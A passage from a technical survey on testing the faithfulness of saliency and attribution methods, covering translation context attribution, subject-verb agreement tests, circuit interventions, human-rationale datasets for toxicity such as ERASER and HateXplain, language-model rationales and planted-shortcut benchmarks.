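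Researchers have since applied similar methods to large language models, whose prompts contain more than a source sentence. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) divides the credit among example translations, the source and the prefix. In one hallucination it includes, the model copied from the first example and the source contributions were abnormal. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) examines translation of whole documents, where the right pronoun can depend on a noun in an earlier sentence. Of the five models tested, the two that translated best had the smallest share of credit on that noun. These models may translate well without the noun, or the method may miss how they use it, and the shares alone are not enough to tell which.

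*TPA* (2025) detects hallucinations by splitting the probability of each next token among seven sources, including the question, the retrieved documents and the text so far. It accounts for part of speech, because a split that is normal for a function word can be suspicious for a name. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's table suggests that part of speech matters in translation too, where it is normal for a model to predict an adposition without relying on the source, but a number predicted that way is probably an error.

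Whether the prefix should get credit depends on the question being asked. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that has written *Le chien est* ("The dog is") and now predicts *noir* ("black"). If the question is why this word came next, it is right to credit the three earlier words, because they help to predict it. If the question is which part of the prompt led to *noir*, the credit has to go to the prompt, with the prefix held fixed. Gold word links concern only the second question. To test answers to the first, people would have to mark which earlier words of a translation determine a later one, as "begin" determines "by" in "begin by", and interventions would have to confirm that the model depends on them.

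## Grammatical agreement as a test of saliency methods

Ding and colleagues recommended subject-verb agreement over word alignment for testing saliency methods. In agreement, it is usually clear which word determines the verb's form. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, and "cabinet" does not affect it. The labels are also easy to produce, because a parser can find the subject of most sentences.

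Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) had already built such a test in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They gave recurrent networks the beginning of a Wikipedia sentence and had them predict whether the next verb was singular or plural. When the prediction was right, they counted a hit for an explanation method if it gave its highest score to the subject.

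They preferred agreement to human judgements of relevance because a classifier may rely on words that people consider irrelevant, which is much the same reason Jacovi and Goldberg later gave. For example, in a collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" are in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns to associate the name with that topic. An explanation method marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. Agreement has similar exceptions. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, although it is not the subject.

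Poerner and colleagues compared saliency methods on an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with two baselines that ignore the model. Choosing a random word found the subject 27 percent of the time, and always choosing the word just before the verb found it 66 percent of the time. Multiplying each word's gradient by its embedding reached 73 percent. Their own method, LIMSSE, reached 67 percent, barely better than choosing the word before the verb. It learns from the network's output on snippets of at most six words, so it cannot detect a subject that is further from the verb.

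### Cues and attractors

Ding and Koehn adapted this test to language models. They called the nouns that match the correct verb's number cues, and the other nouns attractors. If $\psi(w)$ is the score that a saliency method gives to word $w$, the method passes when

$$\max_{w \in \text{cues}} \psi(w) > \max_{w \in \text{attractors}} \psi(w)$$

if the model chose the correct form, and when the inequality is reversed if the model chose the wrong one.

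The phrase "the consultant that loves the parents" needs a singular verb next, so "consultant" is the cue and "parents" is the attractor. If the model predicts a singular verb and the method gives "consultant" 0.3 and "parents" −0.2, the method passes because the cue scores higher. If the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, the method passes only if "parents" scores higher, since a singular noun is an unlikely reason for a plural verb. The test therefore covers the model's mistakes, which Jacovi and Goldberg had criticised gold labels for leaving out.

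In both cases, the method passes if the noun with the highest score has the number that the model predicted. This is a weaker requirement than finding the subject. A program that takes the model's prediction and highlights any noun of that number would pass every time without using the model's internals. So although a low pass rate is a serious problem, a high one is only weak evidence that a method is faithful.

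Ding and Koehn replaced the model's output layer with one that predicts only the verb's number. This keeps "polling station" from getting credit for the choice of "vote". They trained the new layer on ordinary text and left the rest of the model unchanged. The drawback is that the saliency scores explain a modified model, whose new layer may use information about number that the original output layer ignored.

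Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, avoid the extra training by explaining the difference between the model's scores for two forms of the same verb. If "polling station" adds 2 to the scores of both "vote" and "votes", its effect cancels out. The difference therefore reflects only the influence on the verb's number.

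### Integrated Gradients and the pass rates

Ding and Koehn compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients. In all three, they multiplied gradients by embeddings to get one score per word. Integrated Gradients starts from an uninformative input, such as one with all embeddings set to zero, and moves in small steps to the real input, adding up the gradients along the way. For word $i$ with embedding $x_i$ and starting value $x'_i$, the score is

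$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the output to be explained. The scores of all the words add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

Like SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients helps when the model is so certain that the gradient has almost vanished. Suppose a single word raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.999 by moving the model's internal score from 0 to 6.9. The slope at the end is only 0.001, so the plain gradient method gives the word about 0.007. Integrated Gradients includes the steeper slopes along the way and gives the word 0.499, the whole increase.

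Ding and Koehn used four datasets. The first contains newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank with at least one attractor. They excluded sentences in which the verb directly follows its subject, because those would have been too easy. The second, Syneval, consists of template sentences like the one about the consultant. The other two datasets test whether a pronoun agrees in gender with a person mentioned earlier. CoNLL has natural passages, usually several hundred words long. Winobias has template sentences such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because", where either "he" or "she" could follow, so Ding and Koehn arbitrarily treated the feminine pronoun as correct.

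The table shows the pass rates for a 16-layer Transformer. Ding and Koehn give the two baselines separately for right and wrong predictions. The baselines here are averages of those figures, weighted by how often the Transformer made each kind of prediction.

| Dataset | Cases | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Chance | Nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 1,448 | 55.1% | 84.2% | 73.4% | 54% | 50% |
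| Syneval | 6,280 | 72.3% | 89.5% | 84.9% | 50% | 43% |
| CoNLL | 586 | 67.4% | 95.6% | 82.9% | 51% | 24% |
| Winobias | 1,000 | 78.1% | 99.4% | 80.6% | 50% | 50% |

On newspaper text, plain gradients are about as good as chance. SmoothGrad is best on all four datasets, but only for this model. On newspaper text, Integrated Gradients does better than SmoothGrad with an LSTM (81.6 against 78.0 percent) and with a QRNN, a faster relative of the LSTM (69.7 against 57.5 percent).

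Plain gradients on the LSTM passed only 30.4 percent of the Syneval cases, far below chance. Each case has one cue and one attractor, so reversing the sign of every score would have raised the pass rate to about 70 percent. The gradients evidently contained information about the nouns, but anyone who relied on the unreversed scores would usually have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Ding and Koehn also tried unsigned scores, which measure only the size of the gradient. With SmoothGrad on the LSTM, these passed 27 percent of Syneval cases when the model was right and 96 percent when it was wrong. Always choosing the nearest noun gives a similar pattern, 14 and 86 percent. The unsigned scores may therefore mostly reflect how close a noun is to the verb.

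SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both require choosing settings, such as the amount of noise for SmoothGrad and the starting input for Integrated Gradients. Ding and Koehn checked their settings on a small held-out set. Arras and colleagues left both methods out of their comparison because such tuning needs ground truth.

### Input and model consistency

The pass rates measure plausibility, or how well explanations match what people expect. Ding and Koehn added two tests of faithfulness, based on the idea that a change that doesn't affect the model's reasoning shouldn't affect the explanation either.

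The input consistency test replaces nouns without changing number or gender. "The nun bought the son a gift" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift", and the explanation of a following "she" should assign importance to the same positions. The model consistency test uses distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original, and compares explanations of the two models on the same sentence. The original Transformer had 16 layers and the smaller one had 4. Both tests use the Pearson correlation between the two sets of word scores, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

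More plausible explanations were often no more consistent. On Syneval, SmoothGrad raised the LSTM's pass rate from 30 to 95 percent, but input consistency fell from 0.53 to 0.48 when the model was right. On Winobias, SmoothGrad raised the QRNN's pass rate from 24 to 79 percent, while input consistency for feminine predictions fell from 0.57 to 0.18. SmoothGrad improved both plausibility and consistency throughout only on the Transformer, where model consistency on newspaper text, for example, rose from 0.16 to 0.58.

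These tests can detect an unstable method but cannot establish that a stable one is faithful. A method that always highlighted the second word would have a perfect correlation in both tests. The model test also makes the doubtful assumption that models with similar outputs work in similar ways. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed the language model Pythia-1b through training. It learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training and remained good at it, but the attention head that mainly carried the subject's number to the verb changed later. If one model can change its mechanism while its behaviour stays much the same, a distilled copy could well use a different mechanism from the original.

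Distillation also affected the pass rates. Integrated Gradients passed 80 percent of Syneval cases on the original QRNN and 98 percent on the distilled one, which had only one fewer layer. Ding and Koehn therefore recommended testing a saliency method on the exact model one wants to explain.

Another common check is whether different saliency methods agree with each other. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, show that the result depends on how one measures agreement. In their toy example, two methods both give nearly all the importance to the word "great" but rank the unimportant words in opposite orders. Their rank correlation is −0.43, while their Pearson correlation is 0.99. Even by the Pearson measure, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.27 on a small Transformer, so at least one of them must often be wrong. High agreement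 is less informative, because methods that share a formula can also share its errors, and this could be true of DeepLIFT and a close variant that agreed perfectly on a recurrent model.

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tests faithfulness more directly by altering text to change the model's prediction, while keeping the altered text similar to the model's usual input. The paper evaluates several methods this way, including Integrated Gradients, on Google's Gemma-2b.

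### When the subject is not the top cue

Given the words "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery" from a newspaper sentence, the distilled Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three saliency methods gave their highest score to "recovery". "Recovery" counts as a cue because it is also singular, so all three methods pass.

The model may really have used "recovery", the most recent singular noun, and been right by luck. It is also quite possible that all three methods are wrong, because they all rely on gradients. Replacing "fact" with "facts" would help show which explanation is correct. If the model still predicted a singular verb, it would not be relying on the subject.

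Ding and Koehn highlighted this example because researchers who train probes usually assume that a model that gets the verb right has used the grammatical subject. Their own results also cast doubt on this assumption. The Transformer chose the right number in 92 percent of the newspaper cases but only 59 percent of the Syneval cases, so it cannot have been following the subject consistently on Syneval. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models struggle with agreement in structures that people find difficult, and suggests that the models may rely on narrower patterns instead of a general rule.

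### Interventions on newer models

In more recent benchmarks, the annotated cue still counts as the right answer. Arras and colleagues built one from natural sentences and used it to test explanations of BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3. One of their measures is the share of the positive score that falls on the subject. *NormXLogit* (2024) adds up the scores of the marked evidence words in pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and describes this as a test of both plausibility and faithfulness. The sum tests faithfulness only if the model uses the marked words, and showing that it does requires separate evidence.

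Yao and colleagues provide such evidence by testing Pythia-1b on pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which differ only in the number of the subject. The fully trained model preferred the right verb for both sentences in 94.8 percent of pairs. The subject must have decided the choice in those pairs because nothing else changed. Therefore $u$, the share of examples on which the model uses the gold cue, is at least about 95 percent on sentences like these. By the earlier bound, scoring a method on whether it reports the subject would misstate its accuracy by at most about five points. "Cabinet" could still have some influence, and the remaining errors did occur when the distracting noun differed in number from the subject.

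They also traced the subject's influence through the model. They used a gradient method to rank neurons, but treated the ranking only as a source of hypotheses and tested the candidates by intervention. This gave them a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. To measure its effect, they used the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of how many times likelier the right verb is than the wrong one. Normally $G = 3.48$. When they replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, the gap fell to 0.76, so the circuit was

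$$\frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%$$

necessary. When they replaced the activations with those from the sentence with the other subject, the gap became −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have made it −3.48, so the circuit was

$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 83\%$$

sufficient. The figures were similar on 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia, at 73 and 82 percent.

Larger models also seem to represent number in a simple way. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, and found that a single direction in the activations of a late layer controlled agreement in each. Reversing this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. This shows that the models use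 an internal representation of number to choose the verb, but not which word the number came from, so it cannot replace a test that changes the subject.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions, called features, that represent number. They found that gradients can miss important features. On one type of sentence in the small model Pythia-70m, a gradient-based search found only one of three plural features that had a strong effect when fully changed. Gradients also missed important features in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, so the researchers tested every feature of the input embeddings by intervention, more than 49,000 in all.

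Interventions can also mislead. When Solinsky and Pakhomov switched on one feature in Pythia-70m at the end of phrases like "The man that the dog sees", the model reliably produced plural verbs. But in normal operation the feature followed the number of "dog", not that of the subject "man", so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with "man". They therefore accepted a feature as part of the explanation only if its ordinary activity also differed between singular and plural subjects.

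In all three models, almost all the number features found in the embeddings marked plural nouns, and the singular seems to be the default. This complicates the choice of ground truth. A saliency method should highlight "keys" if the model writes "are" because "keys" carries a plural feature. But if the model writes "is" because "key" carries no plural feature, that word may contain little for the method to detect. Singular and plural verbs should therefore have separate scores, because a low score on singular verbs could reflect how the model represents number rather than a fault in the method.

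## Human-marked evidence for toxicity and other text judgements

Unlike subject-verb agreement, judgements such as toxicity have no rule that determines which words matter, so the ground truth has to come from readers. Annotators label a text and then highlight the words that justify the label, which researchers call a rationale. Classifiers that flag comments for moderators make the same judgement, so researchers can use rationales to test explanations of a decision that matters for safety.

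### ERASER

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven existing datasets with human rationales into one format. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, whether a source text supports a claim, and whether a clinical trial found that a treatment had an effect.

Many of the original annotators had marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so a method that highlighted an equally good unmarked passage would lose points. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people, including four medical professionals for the trial reports, to mark all the evidence in parts of three datasets. In the film reviews, the original marks covered about 7 percent of the text. In the 50 validation-set reviews that the new annotators marked exhaustively, the marks covered 19 percent.

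Cohen's kappa for the rationales ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 on the six datasets where it was measured. For three of these, each annotator was compared with the majority vote, which presumably included that annotator's own marks and so inflated the agreement.

ERASER scores the overlap between the highlighted words and the human rationale in several ways. Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words in both divided by the number in either, and an IOU above 0.5 counts as a match. IOU F1 is calculated from these matches, and token F1 from individual words. For methods that score every word, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises agreement across all cut-offs.

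Two further scores don't use the human marks. If $x$ is the text, $y$ the label the model predicted and $r$ the highlighted words, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. Comprehensiveness is high if removing those words makes the model much less confident. Sufficiency is, confusingly, better when it is low, because that means the highlighted words alone give nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

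Suppose a classifier gives "The immigrants next door are complete idiots" a 0.95 probability of being toxic, and the annotators marked "complete idiots". Two methods explain the prediction.

| Highlighted words | IOU with the human marks | Probability without these words | Comprehensiveness | Probability from these words alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are complete idiots" | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
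| "immigrants" | 0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The first explanation counts as a match with the annotators, but the classifier barely depended on the insult. The second has no overlap with the annotators' marks, yet it describes this classifier better because the classifier reacts to the word "immigrants".

DeYoung and colleagues found real cases that resemble the first row. They compared attention with LIME, which repeatedly alters the text and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The table gives AUPRC followed by comprehensiveness, which they averaged over removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

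| Dataset | F1 of the classifier | Attention | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.01 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.07 / 0.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.97 | 0.42 / 0.13 | 0.28 / 0.19 | 0.26 / 0.06 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.66 | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.19 / 0.03 |
| e-SNLI (inference between sentences) | 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.08 |

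On BoolQ, attention agrees with the human marks far better than LIME does, but removing the words it ranks highest barely changes the classifier's prediction. That classifier was poor, so there may have been little to explain. The film reviews are better evidence because the classifier was very good. Attention again agreed more with people, while LIME found words that mattered more to the prediction. Across all seven datasets, attention had the higher AUPRC on five and LIME had the higher comprehensiveness on all seven. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it chooses words by altering the text in much the same way that comprehensiveness does.

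### HateXplain and the toxic-spans data

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, applied ERASER's scores to hate speech. They collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab by searching for words on lists of abusive terms. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the final label. For the hateful and offensive posts, two or three people, not always those who had chosen the label, highlighted the words that justified it. They highlighted an average of about 5.5 words per post, and posts averaged 23 words.

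The toxic-spans data come from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform for news sites. *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that used 10,629 comments earlier raters had judged toxic. Two to seven new raters marked the toxic parts of each comment. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) describes an overlapping set of 11,035 comments with three raters each.

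Annotators often disagreed in both projects. In HateXplain, all three annotators chose different labels for 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues left out of their analysis. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa, was 0.46 for the labels. The average overlap between two annotators' highlights was 0.54, against 0.36 for random highlights of five words. The random figure is surprisingly high, possibly because many of the posts are short. Two random picks of five words from a post of average length would overlap by only about 0.13.

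For the 2022 data, five raters marked a sample of 87 comments, all of which earlier raters had judged toxic. All five agreed that a comment was toxic in only 31 cases. Average kappa for the highlighted characters was 0.65 on those 31 and 0.48 on all 87. So people who agree that a comment is toxic agree fairly well about which parts are toxic, and much of the disagreement is about whether the comment is toxic at all. In the competition data, kappa was 0.61 on 35 comments and stayed above 0.55 in larger samples.

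The projects also merged the marks differently. Mathew and colleagues averaged them and used a softmax to turn the averages into weights that sum to one. If all three annotators marked the first word of a four-word post, two marked the second and none marked the last two, the averages are 1, 0.67, 0 and 0, and a plain softmax gives weights of 0.41, 0.29, 0.15 and 0.15. To reduce the weight on unmarked words, Mathew and colleagues first divided the averages by a small number. Dividing by 0.2 gives weights of 0.83, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01. The toxic-spans projects kept a character only if more than half the raters had marked it, which left about 5,000 of the 11,035 comments with no toxic span.

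Majority voting discards the minority's marks, whereas word alignment keeps them as acceptable answers by labelling them "possible" links. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters on HateXplain and on 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments annotated by two experts. They trained BERT classifiers to match their attention to the human marks. On the Portuguese data, replacing the majority's marks with every word that either expert had marked lowered IOU F1 from 0.72 to 0.32, while accuracy stayed at 90 percent. On HateXplain, the same change lowered IOU F1 only from 0.54 to 0.48.

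Neither source of data covers harmless posts that a classifier flags, the mistake that moderators may most want to understand. HateXplain's annotators highlighted nothing in normal posts, and *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) points out that the competition data contain only toxic comments.

### Whether accurate classifiers agree with people

Mathew and colleagues concluded that models that classify well do not necessarily give plausible or faithful rationales. The table shows some of their results for BERT and a recurrent network with attention. They trained one version of each on the labels alone and another on the labels plus the human marks, and took the five highest-scoring words as the explanation.

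| Model | Training | Explanation | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Labels | Attention | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.278 |
| Recurrent | Labels | LIME | 0.621 | 0.162 | 0.386 | 0.308 |
| Recurrent | Labels and marks | Attention | 0.629 | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.281 |
| Recurrent | Labels and marks | LIME | 0.629 | 0.174 | 0.407 | 0.343 |
| BERT | Labels | Attention | 0.690 | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.447 |
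| BERT | Labels | LIME | 0.690 | 0.118 | 0.468 | 0.436 |
| BERT | Labels and marks | Attention | 0.698 | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.424 |
| BERT | Labels and marks | LIME | 0.698 | 0.112 | 0.452 | 0.500 |

In HateXplain, whether the more accurate classifiers agree better with the annotators depends on the score. The more accurate BERT models agree less with the annotators than the recurrent models do by IOU F1, but more by token F1 when LIME provides the explanations for both. The threshold in IOU F1 is probably part of the reason. If a method and the annotators each choose five words, they must share at least four to count as a match, so a model that usually finds three gets no credit for those three.

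The 2022 toxic-spans paper trained two classifiers on whole comments and used their attention to find the toxic parts. BERT was much better than a recurrent network at telling toxic comments from others, with an AUC of 96.1 percent against 90.9 percent (chance is 50 percent). But its attention matched the human marks less well, with an F1 of 49.1 percent against 57.7 percent. BERT's F1 may be lower because the researchers averaged all the attention heads in its last layer, which also works badly in translation models. When they gave the recurrent network more training data, its AUC rose to 94.2 percent and its F1 to 58.8 percent.

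The paper also leaves out a baseline needed to interpret these F1 scores. A method gets a perfect score on a comment with no agreed toxic span if it highlights nothing. About 5,000 of the 11,035 comments have no such span, so a program that never highlights anything would score around 45 percent, only slightly below BERT's attention.

In the competition, a few teams explained toxicity classifiers that had never seen the human marks. The F1 scores were 38.3 percent for deleting words from the input of a recurrent network, 50.1 percent for its attention, 59.2 percent for LIME with a simple linear classifier, and 59.9 percent for BERT with SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. A list of words that people had often marked in the training data beat all of these methods with 65.0 percent, although, like GIZA++ in the tests of attention, it did not use the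 model. The list's advantage came from the human marks, since the best list that used only outside resources scored 51.0 percent. The winning system, which was also trained on the marks, scored 70.8 percent.

### When a low score describes a bad model

A classifier may label a sentence toxic because it contains a slur or the name of a group, while people judge what the sentence means. An explanation that highlights the group's name then describes the classifier correctly, and its low overlap with the human marks comes from a fault in the classifier. This is the main objection to using rationales as ground truth for interpretability, a version of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against gold labels.

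The same fault can also occur when overlap is high. In HateXplain, the three most common content words in the rationales, mostly slurs, occur in 30 percent of the hateful posts, and the figure for offensive posts is 47 percent. Most of the toxic spans in the competition's training data are single words such as "stupid" and "idiot". A classifier that only detects such words would often match the annotators without taking the meaning of the text into account.

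In one ERASER experiment, low overlap with human rationales almost certainly reflects the evidence the model used. DeYoung and colleagues trained a system in two parts, one that selects words and another that predicts the label from only those words. On e-SNLI, the system had an F1 of 0.92 and an IOU F1 of 0.69 when trained on both human rationales and labels. When it was trained on labels alone, F1 was still 0.90, but IOU F1 was only 0.26. The second part never receives the unselected words, so it must have reached nearly the same F1 from different evidence. However, the first part processes the whole text, and its choice of words might itself give away the answer.

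This kind of mismatch is useful to whoever runs the classifier if a deletion test confirms the explanation. In the example above, removing "immigrants" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, so the classifier may flag harmless posts about immigrants. If the probability had stayed at 0.95, the explanation would have been wrong, and the mismatch would not have been evidence of a problem with the classifier. Replacing "immigrants" with "neighbours" would be a better test, because deleting the word leaves a broken sentence.

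ERASER and HateXplain test an interpretability method by deleting the words it highlights. Researchers could also delete or replace the words that annotators marked, which would show how often the classifier depends on them. This would provide the missing estimate of $u$, the share of examples on which the model uses the gold cue.

### Training attention to match the marks

Some researchers train the classifier's attention to match the human rationale. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, did this with one attention head in BERT. They penalized the squared difference between the head's weights and the human marks, then used the same head as the explanation. As they increased the penalty, IOU F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.019 to 0.572, with little effect on classification.

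They describe the resulting explanations as more faithful, but the evidence is mixed. At their chosen penalty, sufficiency was better than Mathew and colleagues had found for ordinary BERT attention (−0.013 against 0.057), while comprehensiveness was slightly worse (0.417 against 0.447). The penalty applied to only one of BERT's 144 attention heads, so the other 143 could still function as before.

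A measure of bias supports this suspicion. Eilertsen and colleagues measured how well the classifier separates toxic from normal posts that mention a particular group, which is hard for a classifier that reacts to the group's name. The score (AUC) stayed between 0.711 and 0.722 at every penalty, so although the explanations became far more human-like, there was no sign that the classifier relied less on identity terms.

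Two of their examples show how little a highlight can explain even when it matches human annotations. In "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants", the trained head puts most of its weight on "hate" and "all". They count this as an improvement over ordinary BERT, which puts its largest weights on "you", "go" and "back", but much of the hostility is surely in the first half of the sentence. In a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur, the head puts 99 percent of its weight on the slur, and the classifier correctly labels the post as inoffensive. Attention weights have no sign, so the highlight looks the same whether a word counts for or against toxicity.

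Eilertsen and colleagues also identified 335 test posts with doubtful labels. Removing them raised accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814, but some increase was inevitable because they found these posts by analysing the model's predictions. They also accept that some of the conflicts may be legitimate disagreement. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports that a similar approach, using gradients as well as attention, improved both plausibility and faithfulness in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

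### Language models as moderators and judges

A large language model can give a verdict on a post and write out the words that supposedly led to it. *MFTCXplain* (2025) compares such stated rationales with human ones, using word overlap and BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. One version of the comparison scores each passage from the model by its best match among all the passages that people marked, which is generous because more human marks mean more chances to match. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) uses the same two measures on models that include a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Prompts that asked for moral reasons along with the verdict worked best.

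Human marks can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge of a language. In a Hindi comment from *X-MuTeST* (2026), the annotator marked expressions that translate as "to feel offended" and "to bark", which are very offensive in Hindi, but the model's rationale did not match these marks. Even perfect agreement would show only that the rationale is plausible, since the model might have reached its verdict in another way and then written a sensible justification.

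*HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) therefore checks more than agreement. Its four measures cover whether the explanation states a clear conclusion, whether the quoted words affect the verdict, whether the explanation identifies the group under attack, and whether these parts are consistent. Hu and Lee applied the measures to six datasets, and human ratings of the explanations agreed strongly with the measures. The second measure is closest to the deletion test needed for a stated rationale.

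Other researchers use language models in place of human annotators. *LIME-LLM* (2026) needed rationales for two datasets that had none, one of film reviews and one of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers checked language models against HateXplain's human marks, gave them 30 hand-marked examples for each new dataset, and had them annotate about 6,000 reviews and 2,426 sentences. They kept an example only if the model's label was correct. As with GPT-5-mini's word links, a good score on these data shows only that a method agrees with a language model.

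The evidence that language models can judge rationales is weak so far. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) had several models assess whether extracted passages justified the predicted outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Llama and Mixtral reached a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 with a legal expert, which is only fair agreement, and Gemma did very poorly on one of the two questions unless it was given examples. These figures are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents. The expert's judgements of a document stayed stable across different rationales, while the language models often disagreed about the same document.

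## Models that follow a known rule or circuit

Annotators can highlight the evidence in a text, but they cannot tell whether a classifier uses it. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the evidence themselves and training a model to depend on it. They then need no annotators, and $u$, the share of examples on which the model uses the gold cue, is close to 1 by design. However, the model is artificial, so a method that explains it correctly may still fail on a model that learned its own rules.

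### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a good reason for it. For example, some film-review classifiers largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens at random positions, and set each label to match the tokens.

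The simplest shortcut is a single token, #0 for one label and #1 for the other. In the "token in context" version, #0 and #1 determine the label only if another token is present. In the "ordered pair" version, a text contains both tokens, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Models trained without the shortcuts classified only 50 percent of the altered test texts correctly, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label. Models trained with the shortcuts classified at least 99.7 percent correctly. If a model uses the shortcut on a share $u$ of texts and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $u + (1-u)/2$, so 99.7 percent implies $u = 0.994$. A low score for a saliency method is therefore almost certainly due to the method rather than the model.

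The table gives results for the longer film reviews, which average about 200 tokens. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the very top.

| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: token in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × embedding | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
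| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from unknown or mask tokens | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

No method is best in every case. Gradient length, which ignores the sign, works very well on BERT but usually finds only one of two planted tokens in the LSTM. The pattern was similar in Ding and colleagues' translation Transformer, where, without SmoothGrad, the unsigned formula did better than the signed one. Settings matter as much as the choice of method. When Integrated Gradients started from padding tokens, it found BERT's single token in 79 percent of short review sentences but only 28 percent of long reviews. When it started from zeros, it found the token in 29 percent of the short sentences and 59 percent of the long reviews.

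The ground truth is less certain for the token in context. Every altered test text contains the context token, so a model that ignored it and followed only #0 and #1 would still be right every time. The training data included counterexamples that pushed the models toward the full rule, but accuracy on these test texts does not confirm that they learned it. Some methods with low precision in that column could therefore be describing the models correctly. Testing the models on texts with #0 but no context token would show whether they use the full rule.

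Anyone who runs this test knows which tokens to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) considered an engineer who doesn't know that a shortcut exists. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. More than 85 percent of these images switched to the signal's class in the models they counted as reliant, compared with fewer than 10 percent in the normal models.

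The table gives the results for plain gradients and the tag. Each number is the visual similarity of two images, where identical images score 1 and random images score close to 0.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the reliant model on a tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
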